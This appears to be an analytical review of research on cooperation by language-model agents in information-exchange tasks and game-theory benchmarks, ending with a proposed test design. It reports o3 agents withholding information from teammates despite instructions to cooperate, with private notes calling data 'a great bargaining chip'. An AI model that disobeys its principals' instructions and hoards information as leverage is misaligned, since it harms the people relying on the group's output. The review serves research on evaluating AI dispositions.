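A group of agents may complete few tasks because its members won't send information, or because they don't request the right pieces or submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece from its listed holders each round, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. They ran each model five times per condition.

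| Model | Tasks completed, as share of ceiling | Requests answered | Tasks with requests automated | Tasks with sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
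| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

(The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it includes unrequested help.)

The method is most useful for comparing o3 with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both did badly on their own, but Flash did well when sending was its only task, while o3 did well when it didn't have to send. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the main problem for o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini was a failure to cooperate, while Flash's was competence.

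Sending also takes some competence, because an agent has to find the request among its messages and then specify the recipient, the exact name of the piece and its value in the right format. Automating the sending removes this work, so o3's 94.9% shows that it can ask and submit, but not that it can keep up with incoming requests. Flash's 86.4% suggests the work isn't very hard, which makes unwillingness a more plausible explanation for o3.

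The study's title refers to another finding, that output had a correlation of just 0.16 with general capability as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. With eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible. Reasoning ability doesn't explain the results either. Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models cooperate less in games where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff, but the most successful model here, Gemini-2.5-Pro, is a reasoning model.

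### Why perfect requests made o3-mini worse

With automated requests, o3-mini fell from 50.4% of the ceiling to 17.2%, and GPT-5-mini fell from 38.6% to 18.6%. Automation should help a group, or at least not harm it, if its members are as willing to send as before. At baseline, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, which is hard to reconcile with unwillingness.

Perhaps the automated system sent more requests than o3-mini could handle. The appendix gives the number of messages per completed task, so we can roughly reconstruct the number of requests and replies in each run. The margins of error on these figures are wide.

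| Model | Condition | Requests | Replies | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Baseline | 230 | 220 | 103 |
| o3-mini | Requests automated | 460 | 350 | 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | Baseline | 570 | 260 | 79 |
| GPT-5-mini | Requests automated | 500 | 320 | 38 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Baseline | 240 | 260 | 161 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Requests automated | 320 | 310 | 202 |

Requests to o3-mini doubled, and the share it answered fell to 76.5%. It still sent more replies than before, but completed a third as many tasks. GPT-5-mini's output halved even though it received no more requests. Some of the extra requests to o3-mini were probably repeats, since each round the system re-requested whatever was still missing, so the failure may have caused part of the increase.

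A lower response rate alone can't explain the drop. If every request had a 76.5% chance of an answer each round, independently of the others, a task's four pieces would take about two rounds to arrive instead of one. Output would then fall to about two thirds of the ceiling, far above 17%, so many of o3-mini's replies must have been of little use. They may have duplicated pieces the recipient already had, or supplied one piece where Gemini-2.5-Pro sent several at once. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game with separate measures of whether an agent acquires information, whether it passes the information on, and whether the information is used. A similar breakdown of o3-mini's messages would show where the process failed.

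The agents may have done poorly partly because they failed to submit tasks they could complete. Yadav and colleagues report that the share of completable tasks o3-mini submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7% when requests were automated. For o3, the share was only 44.6% even at baseline. The measure can't be quite what they describe, because ten agents with two open tasks each can leave at most 20 completable tasks unsubmitted. Since o3 submitted 34, its true share must have been at least 63%. But if the figures reflect any difficulty with submitting, they are evidence against unwillingness to help being the whole explanation, because even an agent competing with the others gains by submitting its own tasks.

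Other results in the appendix make the diagnosis even less certain. o3-mini's baseline response rate is 94.6% in one table and 70.5% in another, with the same number of completed tasks in both. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini may not have become any less responsive when requests were automated. The second table also covers games of 10 and 30 rounds. GPT-5-mini answered every request in 10-round games but only 55% in 20-round games, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate fell from 100% in 10-round games to 87% in 30-round games. Agents may overlook requests more easily as the message history grows.

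Extra traffic doesn't always cause a collapse, however. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 agents, o3-mini received about a third more requests per agent but completed only 9% fewer tasks per agent. o3's efficiency hardly changed, going from 17.2% with ten agents to 18.4% with 20 when calculated the same way for both. Yadav and colleagues report that efficiency fell sharply for nearly every model, with o3's dropping from 44.6% to 18.4%, but they used a different measure for each group size. Their figures for 20 agents are completed tasks divided by 400.

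Request volume may therefore have contributed to o3-mini's poor result, but it is not a sufficient explanation, and neither is unwillingness.

### What the agents wrote about their choices

On each turn, every agent also filled in a field called "private thoughts", which the other agents couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

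Yadav and colleagues conclude that the uncooperative models failed by choice, not because they misunderstood. This is plausible for o3, but not for o3-mini, which used phrases about withholding in only 0.1% of its entries. It rarely used them even though it did badly in those runs, completing an average of just 27 tasks.

Even for o3, the entries are uncertain evidence of motive. Yadav and colleagues say that agents wrote their thoughts before choosing their actions, but the prompt's response format puts the actions first, followed by thoughts "explaining your complete strategy". An agent that followed this order may have been justifying choices it had already made. The search for key phrases is also crude, since "leverage" can just mean "use".

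The prompt also tells agents to use a command to "transfer" information but doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent that thinks it will lose what it sends has a selfish reason to withhold it. One of the o3 entries that Yadav and colleagues quote as an example of strategic withholding fits this misunderstanding well: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." An attentive agent could notice after its first transfer that the piece was still on its list. Stating the rule in the prompt would be an easy way to test how much of o3's behaviour depends on this misunderstanding.

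Gemini-2.5-Pro's explanations aren't clear evidence of goodwill either. In the example Yadav and colleagues quote, it answers requests first "to build goodwill", but a selfish agent might do the same if it expected to need help later.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. One added an explicit protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the Revenue Board, public system messages, and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

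| Model | Baseline | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing | Hidden rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

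The paper interprets these results as support for its diagnosis that the protocol helps models that lack competence and the bonus helps those that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit, since the bonus nearly tripled its output. But GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, although the decomposition had attributed its problem to cooperation, and o3-mini gained least from the bonus. The protocol also addresses more than incompetence, because one of its three steps tells agents to send information.

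DeepSeek-R1's gains are probably exaggerated because its baseline looks unusually low. It completed less than half of the theoretical maximum in the baseline 20-round games, but about 76% in 10-round games and 72% in 30-round games.

Hiding the rankings might have made the agents less competitive, but it also removed part of each agent's memory, which could have helped on its own. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it saw one earlier round, and 25% when it saw 80. Two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated almost every time however many rounds they saw, so the effect of memory varies between models.

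### What the bonus proves

If o3 withheld information because it strongly wanted to beat the other agents, a small bonus shouldn't have helped much. A piece is worth about $2,500 to the recipient on average, since four of them make a $10,000 task. With the $1,000 bonus, an agent should therefore send if its *a* is above −0.4. The last missing piece of a task is worth the full $10,000, so the threshold there is −0.1. The bonus should persuade a selfish or mildly spiteful agent to send, but not one that puts finishing ahead above everything else. o3's output improved with the bonus, which suggests that any spite was mild. Hiding the Revenue Board raised o3's output by only 8 tasks, which could easily be chance. This is another reason to doubt that o3 was trying to beat the others.

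But o3's improvement with the bonus doesn't prove that it was selfish. No model receives any money, so only the prompt changed. An obedient agent would also respond to the new prompt, because the bonuses add to the total revenue it is supposed to maximize. Mentioning a reward for sending may also draw attention to an action the agent had neglected, or outweigh a mistaken fear of losing the piece. Selfishness alone can't explain o3's behavior, because a selfish agent would answer every request if each answer earned it $1,000. The share of requests that o3 answered rose only from 60% to 69%, so most of its improvement must have come from more useful replies, more requests or better submission.

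Unlike other rewards, those given during training change the model itself. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that models shared more of their private information after being rewarded in training for supplying and requesting what the team needed.

The prompt told o3 to cooperate and maximize total revenue, so its failure to do so is by definition partly a failure to follow instructions. It most likely disobeyed because it treated the exchange of information as a negotiation, since it talked about leverage and trades. The prompt describes a company and lists each agent's earnings in dollars, contrary to Yadav and colleagues' statement that this framing arose without any financial cues. A model that has learned how people write about business could easily take those details as signs that it should bargain.

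Waiting for something in return before sending anything could do a lot of damage in a group of identical agents, even if none of them has any ill will. If all ten wait, each holds up the others. The poor result for o3 therefore applies to a group made up entirely of o3 agents. A single o3 agent grouped with nine agents that share freely would have much less reason to bargain and might behave quite differently.

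### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and there appears to be no published replication on their successors. Later studies of agents that share information suggest that failures often have little to do with willingness to help. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), where agents must combine information scattered among them, the most common failure was answering too early. One agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 456 records of failed communication between agents, and only 29 involved an agent or part of the system failing to pass on relevant information clearly. Teams can also do badly when their members communicate well. In *CRAFT* (2026), agents that made careful use of what only they could see gave more corrections, which led the agent building a structure to remove too much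 of it.

These studies didn't compare an agent's own earnings with the group's, so they can't show whether newer models would bargain as o3 did. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) comes closer to testing free help, because its agents could leave intermediate results where a partner would find them. Gemini 3.7 Flash never did so in 100 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano always did. But the agents weren't told they had a partner, and the prompt described the memory store as being for their own convenience, so these differences reflect note-taking habits more than goodwill. Agents that know about each other can be very willing to help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that agents on four models often did favours for each other without any shared reward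 or instruction to help.

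## Whether a model's choices carry over to other wordings and games

An experimenter can describe the same prisoner's dilemma as an arms negotiation or as a bare table of payoffs. If a model gives the other player's payoff a fixed weight, *a*, the description shouldn't affect its choices. But in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated on both sides in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas when they were told as stories and in almost none when it was shown only the payoffs.

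### Stories and payoff tables

GPT-5.1 wrote the benchmark's 1,535 stories, starting from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of harms that AI might cause. The stories include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 snowdrift games (which the benchmark calls Chicken), 317 stag hunts, 180 pure coordination games and 28 common-interest games. The other 141 are "battle of the sexes" games, in which two players want to match but prefer different options. In one dilemma, two rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. In another, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial decide whether to explain every risk or hurry patients into signing. The stories rank the outcomes for each player but don't give them numerical values.

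A model reads each story from both sides and recommends an action each time. It gets credit only if the two actions together produce the highest total payoff. The 15 models did this in 61% of the scenarios. In the dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time and both defected 32% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, one side cooperated and the other defected, so about 57% of individual choices were cooperative.

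The table below shows how often six of the models reached the highest total. The figures for payoff tables come from adding the published changes to the story rates, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Dilemmas as stories | Dilemmas as tables | Snowdrift as tables | Stag hunts as tables | Common-interest games as tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 94% | 90% | 100% |
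| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 82% | 22% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 92% | 43% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 0% | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 94% | 40% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 92% | 37% | 100% |

Across the 490 dilemmas shown as tables, both sides defected 91% of the time on average. For 11 of the 14 models tested on them, both sides defected at least 99% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.5 showed some last-round cooperation in Affonso's dilemmas, which also had no story. Earlier rounds probably prompted this, since the model showed no sign of goodwill towards a stranger when there was only one round.

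Chance can't explain differences this large. When Cobben and colleagues gave 13 models 278 of the stories five times each, 92% of the results matched the most common result for that model and story. The models also showed little sign of cooperating in stories because they recognized a test. A judge model flagged this in only 9 of 2,666 reasoning records, though for half the models it had only summaries of their reasoning.

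### What the story adds

The stories include people whom the payoff tables leave out. If both psychiatrists cut corners, their patients suffer, but the table lists payoffs only for the psychiatrists. A model that cared about the patients but not the rival psychiatrist would cooperate in the story and defect when given only the payoff table, with no change in its values. The models were also advising the psychiatrist or the minister instead of playing for themselves, so it isn't clear whose payoff a selfish model would have tried to maximize.

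Another possibility is that a bare payoff table looks like a textbook exercise, where the standard answer is to defect. Cobben and colleagues came close to testing this when they added the payoffs to the stories. In the dilemmas and snowdrift games, averaged over 14 models, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points, while the share that were equilibria rose by 7.7 points. The patients are still in these versions, so concern for them can't explain the drop.

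However, the numbers give the models new information. A model can tell from a story that defecting against a cooperator is best for the defector, but not by how much. At the average balance of payoffs in the benchmark's dilemmas, a player who expects cooperation should return it if its *a* is above about 0.28. A model with an *a* of 0.2 might cooperate when it has to guess the payoffs but defect when it can see them. The effect also varied by model. The rate of best totals fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B.

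Removing the story altogether had a larger effect, lowering the rate of best totals in the same two games by 23 to 26 points, depending on how we weight the games. Numbers alone therefore seem to account for less than half of the change, and the content of the stories may explain much of the rest. Testing a story with no outsiders, or a table with an extra entry for the public, would help show whether the models were protecting other people or responding to the style of the question.

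### Cooperation that may be caution

When they saw only the payoffs, most models kept cooperating in snowdrift games but not in dilemmas. In snowdrift, both players get the worst outcome if neither gives way, so even a selfish player has good reason to cooperate when it can't predict its partner. The difference between the games therefore doesn't show that the models' goodwill persisted in one and vanished in the other.

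Cobben and colleagues tested six models with different versions of a prompt. Some versions said that the other party had promised to give way, or had signed a binding contract to do so. The share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 26% with promises and to 38% with contracts, even though both should have made cooperation safe. Each side apparently tried to exploit the other's promise.

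This result suggests that much of the original cooperation came from avoiding the risk of a crash, but it doesn't show that the models are purely selfish. In a third of the snowdrift scenarios, one player's gain from exploiting a partner who gives way exactly equals the partner's loss, and in most of the others the two are close. So anyone with an *a* somewhat below 1 would hold out against a partner who was certain to give way.

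On the payoff tables, the two sides played by Llama 3.2 3B always made the same choice in coordination games, always defected in dilemmas and almost never chose stag in stag hunts. In the common-interest games they never reached the best outcome, although one action was better for both players whatever the other did. The simplest explanation is that the model always chose the second action listed, which in the dilemmas produces a perfect score for equilibrium play. Cobben and colleagues describe most models as becoming more rational without the story, but Llama's results in the 28 common-interest games are evidence that it did not.

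### Friends and business partners

Lorè and Heydari (2024) varied the setting and the game separately in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*. They had three models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2, play four games in five settings, 300 times for each combination. The settings included a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting than on the game, while GPT-4's depended more on the game. LLaMa-2 responded strongly to both.

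Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) give cooperation rates for the business and friends settings in *Same Game, Different Story*. They read the rates off Lorè and Heydari's published charts rather than running new trials, so the figures are approximate.

| Model and setting | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, business | 9% | 13% | 17% | 19% |
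| GPT-3.5, friends | 32% | 34% | 34% | 43% |
| GPT-4, business | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-4, friends | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2, business | 3% | 14% | 57% | 86% |
| LLaMa-2, friends | 91% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

In the business setting, GPT-4 mostly followed the same rule as the optimists at the Barcelona games festival, who cooperated when R was above T. In the friends setting, it nearly always cooperated. Expecting more cooperation from a friend than from a business rival can't explain this change, because a selfish player who expects cooperation should still defect in the prisoner's dilemma and in snowdrift.

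The model may have put more weight on a friend's payoff, as people do. The setting may also have led it to treat the game as a different one. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), reports that GPT-4 explained its choices between friends by the value of a long-term relationship, even though the prompt described the game differently. If GPT-4 treated the friends as likely to meet again, cooperation could have been in its own interest even with *a* at zero.

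GPT-3.5 usually defected even in harmony, but it probably didn't process the payoffs well enough for this to be spite. It made basic arithmetic errors when it explained its choices, and its defection rates barely differed between games in either setting. Lorè and Heydari suggest that defecting in harmony was irrational or even spiteful. A pure rival would indeed defect there, because their version of harmony has T above S, and would also defect in the other three games.

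*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) points out that none of the five settings was designed to make a moral choice conflict with a strategic one. The friends setting suggests who the other player is, but defecting hurts nobody outside the game, so the setting's large effect shows that a story can change a model's choices without involving outsiders. All three models are old, though. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded little when Cobben and colleagues added payoffs to a story, so newer models may also respond less to a change of setting.

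Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score that measures how little a model's choices change between settings, with 1 meaning no change. GPT-3.5 gets 0.97, GPT-4 0.65 and LLaMa-2 0.73. GPT-3.5 scores highest despite understanding the games least, because a model that ignores the payoffs can still choose consistently. They acknowledge this and treat robustness as separate from competence.

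Their headline figure is less useful. They report that the friends setting raised cooperation by 31 percentage points (95% interval: 30 to 32), but they first reduced every effect by 30% to be conservative. The average increase in the table is 44 points, well outside their interval. An arbitrary reduction doesn't correct for errors in reading a chart, and the narrow interval makes the result look more precise than it is.

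### Multiplying every payoff

Changing a game's story risks changing what the players care about. Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a cleaner test because it leaves the game strategically unchanged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) does this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, using FAIRGAME, a framework that runs games between language models.

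The numbers in their game work as penalties. The paper ranks them as gains, but its labels for the two actions make sense only if lower numbers are better. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator 10. Defecting against a cooperator lowers a player's penalty by 2 and raises the partner's by 8, so a player should cooperate with a cooperator in a single round if its *a* is above 1/4. If every penalty is ten times larger, these changes become 20 and 80, but the threshold is still 1/4. The amount of future play needed to sustain cooperation doesn't change either, since it also depends only on ratios.

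Huynh and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern, and at the smallest scale in Vietnamese its choices seemed aimed at increasing its penalties. A fixed weight on the partner's payoff cannot produce any of these shifts.

Larger stakes can give people a reason to think harder, or make generosity feel more expensive. The models received nothing at any scale. They may have imitated how people treat small and large sums, or had more trouble interpreting 0.6 than 6. Writing the same penalties in cents instead of dollars could separate these explanations, because it would change the digits but not the imagined stakes.

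The paper prints the smallest payoff table with the two one-sided outcomes swapped, which is probably a misprint, because Huynh and colleagues say the order of the payoffs stayed the same. If the models did see that version, cooperation was dominant, and GPT-4o's extra defection is even harder to explain. The prompts gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, so the results show how models act out a role at different payoff scales more than how they behave by default.

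Translating a game can also change a model's choices. Huynh and colleagues ran a three-player public goods game in English and Vietnamese. When the models were given a cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed far more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally in both. GPT-4o had only six runs, so the size of its gap is uncertain.

In the same game, the models did respond to a change in incentives. Raising the multiplier from 1.1 to 2.9 raises the return on contributions, *m*, from 0.37 to 0.97. The minimum weight a player must put on each partner's payoff for contributing to be worthwhile falls from 0.86 to 0.02. All three models generally contributed more at the higher multipliers, which fits some concern for the others, although players also lost less by contributing by mistake.

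### Unfamiliar partners and situations

An agent that cooperates reliably with partners it knows may fail with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested this using Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. Contestants could practise on one set of scenarios, but the organizers judged their agents on 14 others, with partners the contestants hadn't seen.

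The scenarios came from five kinds of situation. Merchants haggled over prices, friends agreed on a pub, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group. In others, the agent joined a group of strangers and had to work out how they did things.

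On a scale from the worst possible score to the best, the average agent got 0.43. Twenty-five teams entered, and only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organizers called the rational agent. When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been fitted too closely to those scenarios.

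A low score in this contest is only weak evidence about an agent's goodwill. The organizers designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could achieve its own goal only by finding gains it could share with others. A selfish agent would want to find those gains too, so the contest mainly measured how well agents recognize and arrange cooperation that benefits them, an ability Smith and colleagues call cooperative intelligence. The contest also included some uncooperative partners, so an agent that cooperated with everyone could lose by doing so.

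Every agent also ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The contestants supplied only the surrounding program, which could give the model a memory, do calculations or guide its reasoning. The differences between agents therefore show how well those programs handled new situations, but not whether a cooperative disposition learned in training persists with new partners. The ceiling the agents shared may just reflect the limits of a small model. Smith and colleagues found that some agents lost track of their objectives, and they often attributed this to the model.

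Players who care about each other can still fail to coordinate, because caring doesn't settle whose preference should win. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in the battle of the sexes, and that this pattern held under several checks. Cobben and colleagues' results are similar. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always cooperated with itself in dilemma stories, but the two sides agreed on an option in only 68% of the battle-of-the-sexes stories and about 11% of the tables.

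### Three things that might carry over

A model's cooperation could carry over to another game in its actions, its rule or its values. The model could keep choosing whichever action people call "cooperate", keep applying a rule such as "copy the partner", or keep giving the partner's payoff the same weight, which may require different actions in different games.

The table below compares agents of each kind with a selfish one. The agent with a weight of 1 maximizes the pair's total. In this comparison, each agent knows its partner's choice, so beliefs don't affect its reply. Each cell gives the reply to a cooperator and then to a defector, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

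| Game and payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Always cooperates | Copies the partner | Maximizes the total | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | C, C | C, D | C, C | D, D |
| Stag hunt (3, 5, 1, 0) | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| Harmony (1, 5, 0, 3) | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Snowdrift (8, 5, 0, 3) | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, C |

In the first three games, the agent that always cooperates and the one that maximizes the total make the same choices. They choose differently in this version of snowdrift, where the pair gets 10 if both drivers shovel and 11 if only one does. If the partner is already shovelling, the agent that maximizes the total stays in the car, because it gains 3 and the partner loses only 2. The selfish agent also stays in the car. Measuring goodwill by counting cooperative choices would therefore give these two agents the same score and rank the one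 that always cooperates above both.

If the agents don't know their partner's choice, they rarely choose differently from each other, even in this game. Let *q* be the probability that the partner shovels. The expected total is 11 − *q* if the agent shovels and 11*q* if it doesn't, so an agent that maximizes the total shovels unless *q* is above 11/12.

A benchmark can easily fail to distinguish a model that works out what is best for everybody from one that has merely learned to pick the cooperative-sounding option. In all of Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas, the total payoff is highest when both players cooperate. A lone cooperator also produces the highest total in just 6.1% of their snowdrift scenarios (about 23), and the standard version of the test doesn't tell the model what the other player will do. The second kind of model could therefore score almost as well as the first.

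Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in the dilemma stories but defected in the tables. If it cooperated in the stories because it gave weight to the other player's payoff, that weight did not carry over to the tables. The only value that could have stayed the same is a concern for people outside the game, because nothing in the tables affected them.

### What training in one game teaches

Developers can change a model's choices by training it as well as by changing the prompt. Cobben and colleagues suggest training as a next step, and cite Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's work on the moral alignment of language-model agents as an example. That work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. What carries over from this training depends on which lessons are compatible with the rewards.

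Suppose a developer rewards a model with the pair's total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating always earns the larger reward, whatever the partner does. The model could learn to maximize the total, but it could just as well learn to choose "cooperate" without looking at the payoffs. Both behaviors earn the same reward in this game, so more training on it can't teach the model which one the developer intended. They would earn different rewards if the developer added the snowdrift game from the table above and let the model see its partner's choice.

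It also matters which game is used for training and which for testing. If a model learns to cooperate in a common-interest game and then cooperates in a one-round dilemma, self-interest can't be the reason, as long as it understands the dilemma. It has either kept a habit or acquired some concern for its partner. Training in a dilemma and testing in a common-interest game shows very little, because a selfish model would also cooperate in the test. A better test for a model trained in dilemmas is the two-person public goods game at *m* = 0.4, described earlier as a test for habit, where contributing lowers the total payoff.

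A developer can also train a model on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares two agents trained on different sets of examples, one generated from a selfish utility function (a formula that ranks outcomes) and the other from a moral one. This approach aims to teach values directly, since the same formula can recommend different actions in different games. In three games, the agents behaved quite differently from each other, and even a fairly small set of examples shifted their estimated preferences substantially from GPT-4o's. Some of their choices still didn't fit their stated beliefs about the other player, so neither agent had fully learned to follow its formula.

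A habit of cooperating can also hurt the model that has it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* cites earlier findings that ethical constraints encourage models to cooperate but may leave them open to exploitation by selfish partners. An agent that always cooperates can be exploited in every dilemma. So can one that maximizes the total payoff, because the total is higher when it cooperates with a defector than when it defects too. Only the agent that copies its partner is protected, but it also defects against a defector in the harmony game, where cooperating would have left both better off.

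## How to build a test that separates disposition from incentive

Comparing versions of a public goods game that differ in one respect at a time can rule out most explanations other than goodwill for a model's contributions. A single game can't show why the model contributes. The test below uses the two-person version, in which the model either contributes or withholds.

| Step | Mistake it guards against |
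|---|---|
| Vary the return, *m*, from 0.4 to 1.5, with several values close to 1, and change nothing else | Taking self-interest for goodwill |
| Include a return of exactly 1, so that helping is free | Taking weak goodwill for selfishness |
| Include returns above 1, where a lone contributor gains but still earns less than its partner | Taking a rival for a selfish player |
| Set the partner's return to zero, so that contributing helps nobody | Taking habit or carelessness for goodwill |
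| Ask what each player would receive in several outcomes | Taking a misreading for a motive |
| Ask for a choice for each contribution the partner might make, or ask what the model expects | Taking pessimism for selfishness |
| Give every model the same scripted partners | Taking the partners' behaviour for the model's own |
| Compare a single round, open-ended play and a known last round | Taking reputation-building for goodwill |
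| Vary the story, the labels and the order of the options | Taking a response to words for a response to payoffs |

Each choice should be made in its own conversation, because earlier choices could influence later ones, and a model that sees only one number change from game to game may infer that it is supposed to react. Gächter and colleagues had the same worry about their participants, who responded to temptation only when they played several games.

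Comprehension questions can also give hints. After every match, the models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) answered questions about the rules, the state of the game and the opponent, and some questions contained words such as "cooperation" and "forgiveness". It is safer to question a fresh copy of the model and ask only for numbers. Even then, a model may calculate the payoffs correctly when asked but ignore them when it chooses, so the questions can't replace the condition in which contributing helps nobody.

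Scripted partners make comparisons between models fair, but a model that knows it is playing against a script may see no reason to care what the script earns. The test can instead replay choices that another model made in an earlier session. But that partner shouldn't be a copy of the model under test. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and Berker, 2026) found that telling models how similar the other agent is to them can induce cooperation. A selfish model might cooperate with a copy because it expects the copy to reason its way to the same choice. Telling the model what its partner has already chosen removes that reason.

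### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, Model A contributes 90% of the time at m = 1.2 and 30% at m = 0.6, while Model B contributes 55% and 45%. A benchmark that used only the dilemma (m = 0.6) would rank B as more cooperative.

A contributed token is worth m − 1 + am to a player who puts weight *a* on the partner's payoff. If the player is inconsistent, we would expect it to contribute more often the more the token is worth. A standard way to write this is

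ln(p/(1 − p)) = k[(m − 1) + am],

where p is the probability of contributing. The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and is zero when p is one half. The number k measures consistency. A player with a k of zero tosses a coin, and one with a very large k almost always takes the option it values more.

Model A's log-odds are 2.20 at m = 1.2 and −0.85 at m = 0.6, which gives two equations:

k(0.2 + 1.2a) = 2.20

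k(−0.4 + 0.6a) = −0.85

Subtracting twice the second equation from the first eliminates *a* and gives a *k* of about 3.9. Substituting that into either equation gives an *a* of about 0.30. The same steps for Model B give a *k* of about 0.6 and an *a* of about 0.11.

| Constructed model | Contributes at m = 0.6 | Contributes at m = 1.2 | a | k | Predicted at m = 0.4 | Predicted at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
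| A | 30% | 90% | 0.30 | 3.9 | 13% | 77% |
| B | 45% | 55% | 0.11 | 0.6 | 42% | 52% |

B therefore has the weaker disposition, even though it cooperates more in the dilemma. At m = 0.6, B contributes 45% of the time, but a completely selfish player as inconsistent as B would contribute 44% of the time, so goodwill adds only one percentage point. A contributes 30% of the time, and a selfish player as consistent as A would contribute 17% of the time, so goodwill adds 13 points.

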